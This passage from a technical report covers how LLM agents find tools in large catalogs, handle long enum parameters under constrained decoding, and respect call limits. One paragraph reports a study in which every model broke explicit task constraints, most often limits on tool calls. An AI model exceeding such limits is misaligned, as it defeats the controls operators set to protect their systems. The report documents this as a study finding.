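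The service ranks the tools in two ways, by similarity of meaning and by shared words. The second ranking catches exact product names and identifiers that the first can miss. It then combines the two ranks:

score = 1 / (k + rank by meaning) + 1 / (k + rank by words)

The constant k keeps a single first-place ranking from dominating the combined score. With k = 60, a tool ranked third in both lists scores 0.032, about twice as much as a tool ranked first in one list and absent from the other.

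With 3,616 tools in the catalog, the search placed the right one in the top 15 in 98.2% of cases, and the model chose it in 81.6%. The search accounted for 1.8 points of the error, and choosing among the 15 accounted for 16.6. A catalog search gives the model a shorter list, but the tools on it are similar, so choosing the right one may still be hard.

### When the shortlist omits the right tool

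A model can't call a tool that the search has missed. Its overall accuracy in choosing tools is

share of requests with the right tool on the shortlist × accuracy when it is there

A longer shortlist raises the first factor but can lower the second. Repantis and colleagues measured both with Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 120 requests. They tested fixed lists and also trained a small program that goes down the ranking and decides after each tool whether to stop.

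| Tools shown | Right tool on the list | Chosen when on the list | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65.0% | 100% | 65.0% |
| 2.2 on average | 76.9% | 93.1% | 71.7% |
| 5 | 84.2% | 87.1% | 73.3% |

Repantis and colleagues emphasize the middle column, where the adaptive list beats the fixed list of five by 6 points, but the two percentages cover different requests. A short list tends to leave out the right tool when it is hard to find, which removes hard cases from the calculation. On the 23 requests where the right tool ranked second to fifth, the list of five always included it, and Claude was right 60.9% of the time. The adaptive list included it 62.3% of the time, and Claude chose it in 76.8% of those cases, so Claude was right on about 48% of these requests. Across all 120 requests, the list of five led to about two more correct choices, so the main benefit of the adaptive list was that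 it used fewer tokens.

The program stopped early partly because of how they rewarded it. They use a measure called bits-over-random, which compares a search program with blind luck:

BoR = log₂(share of lists with the right tool / share expected by chance)

If one tool out of N is right, a random list of K tools contains it with probability K/N. With 370 tools, the single-tool list scores log₂(0.65 × 370) ≈ 7.9 bits, and the list of five scores log₂(0.842 × 74) ≈ 6.0 bits. The measure therefore ranks the single-tool list first, although that list had the lowest overall accuracy.

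Correcting for chance is more useful for judging a search program on a small catalog. Repantis, Singh and colleagues (2026) point out in *The 99% Success Paradox* that a program can score very well by chance if it returns a long shortlist. If 5 of an agent's 50 tools are relevant to a request, a random list of 30 will include at least one relevant tool 99% of the time.

Searches miss the right tool much more often in some catalogs than in others. On about 44,000 tools divided into three catalogs, the best version of Sengupta and colleagues' main system found only 54% of the needed tools in its top ten. Many of the requests don't mention the kind of tool needed. Someone planning a barbecue may need a weather forecast, for example, but a search for "barbecue" won't find one. The system therefore asks a model to describe tools that would help, then searches for those descriptions, which adds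 3 to 8.5 seconds per request. Without training, the system found 49% of the needed tools.

Requests can also contain too little text to search with. Some users of the Alibaba service enter only an identifier, such as a server's code. On traffic that included such requests, the top 15 contained the right tool 80.8% of the time. Li and colleagues added rules that recognize the format of a code and translate it into words such as "compute instance", and the figure rose to 99.7%. The same approach should work for a factory, where a rule could recognize WO-0147 as a work order.

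Using search to narrow a short list of tools may do more harm than good. When Chen and colleagues cut their lists of 20 tools to the five best matches, the 1.5B model improved from 29.5% to 45.3%, but the 7B model fell from 63.9% to 54.3%. The shortlist added no new tools, so the loss probably came from tools that the search left out. Their own method avoids this by considering all 20 tools. It splits them into groups, has the model attempt a call from each group, discards calls that break the schema, and lets the model choose among the remaining tools. This raised the 3B model from 45.0% to 56.5%, but it takes up to seven model calls instead of one.

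Tasks that need several tools are harder still. To create a load balancer on Alibaba Cloud, an agent first has to set up a network, but a search for "load balancer" may return only the last tool in the chain. In a set of 3,616 tools, a single search found all the necessary earlier tools for only 24.5% of requests. Letting the model search again raised this to 56.1% but added about one round trip per request. Li and colleagues then worked out in advance which tools depend on which, so that the service could return the whole chain at once. This method found all the necessary earlier tools for every request.

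Those extra searches matter when an agent has a call limit. Anthropic notes that each search adds a round trip, and that loading all the tools is usually faster when there are fewer than about ten. In its agent kit, a model may also have to repeat a search after the program shortens a long conversation. Under Chethan's limit of three rounds, two searches would leave only one round for the task itself and none to correct a wrong station code.

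## Enforcing and shortening a long option list

After an agent picks the right tool, it still has to write a value from the enum. Chethan's validation gate checks the value after the model writes it, while constrained decoding prevents the model from writing an invalid value. However, the model still has to read the whole list, and it can still choose a valid value that is wrong.

### Constrained decoding, token by token

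At each step, a model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability. With constrained decoding, the program steps in before each choice:

1. It works out which tokens could continue the text so far toward at least one value on the list.
2. It sets the probability of every other token to zero.
3. It rescales the remaining probabilities so that they add up to one, and the next token comes from those.

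*Attention Meets Reachability* (2026) proves that any output finished this way is valid. The proof applies to any model, even one that chooses at random, so it doesn't show that the value is correct.

Suppose a plant has three stations, and for some request the model gives north-1 a probability of 0.30, north-2 0.25 and south-1 0.45. The model writes the area first and then the number, so the token "north" has a probability of 0.30 + 0.25 = 0.55, against 0.45 for "south". Greedy decoding, which Chethan's assistant used at temperature 0, always picks the most likely token, so the model writes "north". The number 1 then has a probability of 0.30 / 0.55 ≈ 0.55, and the model chooses north-1, although south-1 was the most likely option.

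The constraint did not cause this error, because it allowed all three values. The combined probability of the two northern stations decided the first step, but only one of them could be chosen in the second. If a program has access to the model's probabilities, it can avoid this error by calculating the probability of each whole value and taking the highest. Otherwise, a developer can give each option a single-token code, so that the model chooses in one step.

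### When blocking tokens changes the choice

The constraint can also cause errors. Suppose the model gives a probability of 0.50 to north-9, a station that has closed, 0.45 to south-1 and 0.05 to north-1. Among the stations still open, south-1 is nine times as likely as north-1. But at the first step the model picks "north", which has a total probability of 0.55, and the program allows it because north-1 is open. At the second step the program blocks the 9, so the model ends at north-1.

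A validation gate might do better here. It would reject north-9 and return the list, and the model could then choose south-1, though this would use up a round.

*The Parser Already Knows* (Özgü, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives a starker example. A model considers 17 valid strings equally likely, but only one starts with 0. If the model is equally likely to start with 0 or 1, constrained decoding produces that string half the time instead of one time in 17.

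Their correction, SHIM, multiplies the probability of each allowed token by an estimate of how likely the output is to end up valid if the model continues from that token without the constraint. In the closed-station example, that chance is 0.05 / 0.55 ≈ 0.09 after "north" and 1 after "south", so the model would choose south-1. SHIM would not change the result in the first example, where every value was valid.

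In tests on database queries and a formal language for bit operations, SHIM's fuller versions came four to five times closer to the model's own preferences among valid outputs than plain constrained decoding did, and took at most 1.25 times as long. Özgü and colleagues did not test enums. SHIM also needs fitting for each set of rules, which would be awkward for a list of work orders that changes every day.

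### What the providers enforce

None of the three large providers documents full enforcement as the default for tool calls. The table combines OpenAI's *Structured outputs* guide, Anthropic's *Structured outputs* and *Strict tool use* guides, and Google Cloud's *Introduction to function calling* and *Structured output* guides.

| Provider | Setting that enforces the schema | Limit on enums | Other limits |
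|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | `strict: true` | 1,000 values per schema; 15,000 characters for one enum of more than 250 values | 120,000 characters of names and values per schema |
| Anthropic | `strict: true` on each tool | No stated number; an error if the compiled schema is too complex | 20 strict tools, 24 optional parameters and 16 parameters with alternative types per request; 180 seconds to compile |
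| Google | VALIDATED or ANY mode (the default is AUTO) | No stated number; many values can cause an error | The schema counts toward the input token limit |

A list of 50 stations is far below OpenAI's limits, and so are the 240 work orders from Chethan's aerospace factory. A list of 10,000 machines is ten times the limit of 1,000 values. In a list of 1,000 values, the character limit allows an average of only 15 characters per value. These limits also change, and OpenAI's limit on the number of values was once 500, according to a developer's post, *500 Enums Limitation in Structured Output*.

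Google's warning about long enums comes from its guide to structured replies, but a similar problem affects tool calls. Zgorzałek (2026), in *Gemini undocumented limits for strongly typed schemas*, describes an agent with about 90 tools whose requests failed without explanation. In ANY mode, the failures began at about 120 enum values of four words each, counted across all tools, while more than 400 one-word values passed. The same schemas worked in AUTO mode. The test is several months old and covers one company's tools, but it suggests that short codes are safer than descriptive values.

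Even in strict mode, a refusal or a reply cut off at its token limit may not follow the schema. Anthropic also doesn't guarantee the capitalization of enum values, so a model may write "Conversation Topic 3" when the list has "Conversation topic 3". A gate that requires an exact match would reject this correct choice and use up a round, so the gate should ignore capitalization.

Enforcing the list can also lead to a bad answer. If the user asks about a station that isn't on the list, the model has to name a different one. OpenAI warns that a model may invent content when the input has nothing to do with the schema, and suggests telling it to return empty parameters in that case. The schema can allow this with a null value. Weaker models may not use it, though, just as GPT-3.5 rarely chose "Something else" when that was the correct answer.

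### How often models leave the list

Without enforcement, a model can write a value that isn't on the list. In *Multi-Label Topic Assignment via LLM Distillation* (2026), an 8-billion-parameter model trained on a fixed set of labels wrote labels outside that set for 100 of 39,172 test examples, or 0.26%. Most of these labels were plausible, such as "shipping-issue". If an agent made this mistake at the same rate, a strict mode would prevent one rejected call in about every 390 calls.

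The problem can be larger when values follow a convention the model doesn't expect. *Closed-Loop Validation-Repair for Healthcare Interoperability* (2026) tested three open models on medical records. Of 106 outputs that broke the schema, 102 had an invalid enum value or a wrong format, such as "CPT_74140" for the billing code 74140.

Many tools don't declare their allowed values. *SilentProbe* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) examined 721,320 parameters in public descriptions of web services and found an enum on only 7.5%. In one search for people by job level, "vp" returned 28,417 results but "vice_president" returned none, with no error, so an agent could easily conclude that there were no vice presidents.

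Twelve models then attempted ordinary tasks on live services. When the description gave only examples of the allowed values, the models missed the right one in all 88 attempts. When it listed every value in prose, they used the values correctly 88% to 91% of the time. When the values were in an enum, none of the 89 attempts failed.

This result counts against one of Zgorzałek's workarounds, which replaces a long enum with free text and a few examples in the description. Zgorzałek also recommends a validation gate like Chethan's. The gate would catch the mistake, but an agent that sees only examples would often need correcting, and each correction takes a round.

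### The cost of reading a long enum

At 6 tokens per value, an enum of 50 values takes 300 tokens and one of 10,000 takes 60,000. In a run with four sequential tool calls, the model processes the enum five times. The last column assumes that the provider charges full price the first time and a tenth of that for each repeat.

| Values in the enum | Tokens per model call | Five model calls | Five model calls with caching (full-price equivalent) |
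|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 300 | 1,500 | 420 |
| 1,000 | 6,000 | 30,000 | 8,400 |
| 10,000 | 60,000 | 300,000 | 84,000 |

Even with caching, the 60,000 tokens would not fit in the 32,000-token window of Chethan's model. The figures are also for only one parameter. Seven of Chethan's twelve tools have a station parameter, so even the 50-value enum would take 2,100 tokens if each tool repeated it. The model may need station names to choose, which would add more tokens.

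Prompt caches usually reuse text only up to the first change, so changing a list can make everything after it more expensive. Suppose a provider has cached an enum of 1,000 values and the 5,000 tokens of text that follow it. Reading the enum five times costs as much as 3,000 full-price tokens. Cutting the list to 50 values for this request reduces that to 420, but the provider has to process the other 5,000 tokens again at full price, which adds 4,500. The shorter list therefore costs 4,920, about two-thirds more than the long one. Putting the changing list after the stable text avoids most of the extra cost.

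A new list can also slow down the first request in strict mode, because the provider has to compile the schema. Anthropic keeps a compiled schema for 24 hours after its last use. A factory with five production lines could prepare one list for each line and reuse them, instead of building a new list for every request.

### Filtering the list and choosing in two stages

The simplest way to shorten a list is to remove values that can't apply. If the program already has a record of which production line the user works on, it can offer only that line's stations. *A Multimodal GUI Architecture for Interfacing with LLM-Based Conversational Assistants* (van Dam, 2025) applies the same idea to tools by giving the assistant the tools for the screen that the user is viewing, plus a few that work everywhere.

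If the program doesn't know the area, the model can choose the area first and then a station within it. The option-count law gives a rough estimate of the benefit. The table assumes a plant with five areas of ten stations each, a model that is right 85% of the time on the full list, and a *c* of 0.8.

| Method | Choices | Estimated accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Full list | 1 of 50 | 85.0% |
| Filter by known area | 1 of 10 | 95.6% |
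| Area, then station | 1 of 5, then 1 of 10 | 97.7% × 95.6% = 93.4% |

These estimates are probably optimistic. If all the bonding stations are in one area, filtering by area removes the easy distractors and keeps the hard ones. The area can also be harder to choose than the station. For example, a user who asks about "the bonding robot" gives a good clue to the station but not to the area.

The evidence for both methods is indirect. Repantis and colleagues report that accuracy was 10 to 16 percentage points lower with 100 retrieved candidates than with 10, and that the longer list used ten times as many tokens. The closest measurement for two-stage choice is the gain from small groups in *Overwhelmed by Choice*. But in that test the winner of every group advanced to the next round, whereas in two-stage choice, choosing the wrong area removes the right station immediately.

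No published experiment appears to have varied only the length of an enum inside a tool schema. Khan and colleagues found the option-count law in Laya, which writes no text and so can't make the north-1 mistake. An LLM that writes codes that share a beginning might lose accuracy faster as the list grows. A useful experiment would compare codes that share a beginning with codes that don't, at several list lengths, with strict mode on and off.

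A filter can also remove the right value. If a user on line 3 asks about a station on line 2, a strict schema that lists only line 3's stations forces the model to choose a wrong one. A null option lets the model report that nothing fits, and the program can then offer the full list.

Two-stage choice doesn't shorten the list if both choices are in the same tool call, because the schema would still need to include every area and every station. The model could also pair a station with the wrong area. Verma (2026), in *Why Does Structured Output Fail?*, points out that developers still need to check that fields agree after the model has written them. To shorten the list, the program has to wait for the model to choose an area, then show only the stations in that area. This takes an extra round if the agent chooses the area with a tool call. The program could instead ask the model for the area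 in a separate, short prompt before the agent starts, which adds a model call but no round.

### Looking up a value

For very long lists, the model can search for the value with a tool. In the forum post *What is best practice for long list of enums?*, a developer describes a program that drew historical maps and needed the exact name of a past country. There were too many countries to list, so the developer added a second tool that returned the countries in a given area in a given year. The post contains no measurements, but it shows why lookups can work well. The model often knows a place and a date even when it doesn't know the exact name in the database.

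In a factory, the process might look like this:

1. The user asks about the bonding robot in building 2.
2. The model calls find_station with the text "bonding building 2".
3. The tool returns up to ten matching codes with their names.
4. The model copies one of the codes into get_station_performance.

The schema no longer lists the station codes, so the station parameter is now free text. The program still needs to validate each code in case the model copies it incorrectly.

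Tool search is the closest measured comparison for a value lookup. It improved accuracy in Anthropic's tests but can miss the right tool. A value lookup can also miss the right value, and is more likely to when a factory uses its own vocabulary, so the search should cover station names and common synonyms as well as codes.

A lookup isn't worth adding for a short list. Suppose it returns 200 tokens at the start of the four-call run, which has a 5,000-token prompt. The extra model call reads 5,000 tokens, and the five later ones read 200 more each, for a total of 6,000. An enum of N values adds 6N tokens to each of the original run's five model calls, or 30N in total, so the two add the same number of tokens at 200 values. With 50 stations, the enum would add 1,500 tokens, a quarter as many as the lookup, and would save a round.

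### Lookups under a round limit

Under Chethan's limit of three rounds, a lookup uses the first. If the model then miscopies the code and the gate rejects it, that uses the second, leaving one for the query. The agent can still answer a simple question, but it can't follow up on what it finds.

Parallel calls help when the lookups are independent. An agent that needs a station code and a failure code can search for both in one round. But if it has to find an order before it can find the station that caused the delay, it needs two rounds, and a single rejected value would use up the last round allowed.

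The number of rejected values depends heavily on the model. Verma gave nine models a three-step task with the schema only in the prompt, and the program retried each failed step up to three times. On one set of questions, Claude Opus 4.8 averaged 3.04 attempts per run, barely above the minimum of three, while Claude Haiku 4.5 averaged 7.96. Verma's schemas were more demanding than a single station code, so most agents should need fewer retries than Haiku did. In the medical study, all three models passed 98% after at most two rounds of repair, and a third round fixed nothing more.

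One response is to exempt lookups from the limit. The agent then keeps all three rounds for real queries, but it can search for "bonding", "bond station", "adhesive" and so on indefinitely. Each search adds a model call and puts another result in the context. Parallel searches can also overload the database that the limit was meant to protect.

Asking the model to keep its searches to a minimum is unlikely to be enough. *CCTU* (2026) tested models on tasks with explicit constraints, and every model broke at least one constraint in more than half of the cases. Of the resource limits, the models most often broke those on the number of tool calls.

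A separate limit for each kind of call, enforced in code, works better. For example, a program could allow two rounds of lookups and three rounds of queries, with at most four calls per round, which limits the agent to 8 lookups and 12 queries. If each round contained only one kind of call, the agent would need at most six model calls, including the final answer. Rejected values should count toward one of the two limits, or the agent could keep inventing codes. The lookup tool should return only codes and names, because if it also returned performance figures, the model could use it to make extra queries.

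The program can avoid some lookup rounds by searching the station list for words in the user's request before the first model call and adding the best matches to the prompt. This works for a question about the bonding robot in building 2, but an agent that discovers the station only partway through, as when it traces a late order, still needs a lookup tool and a round in which to use it.
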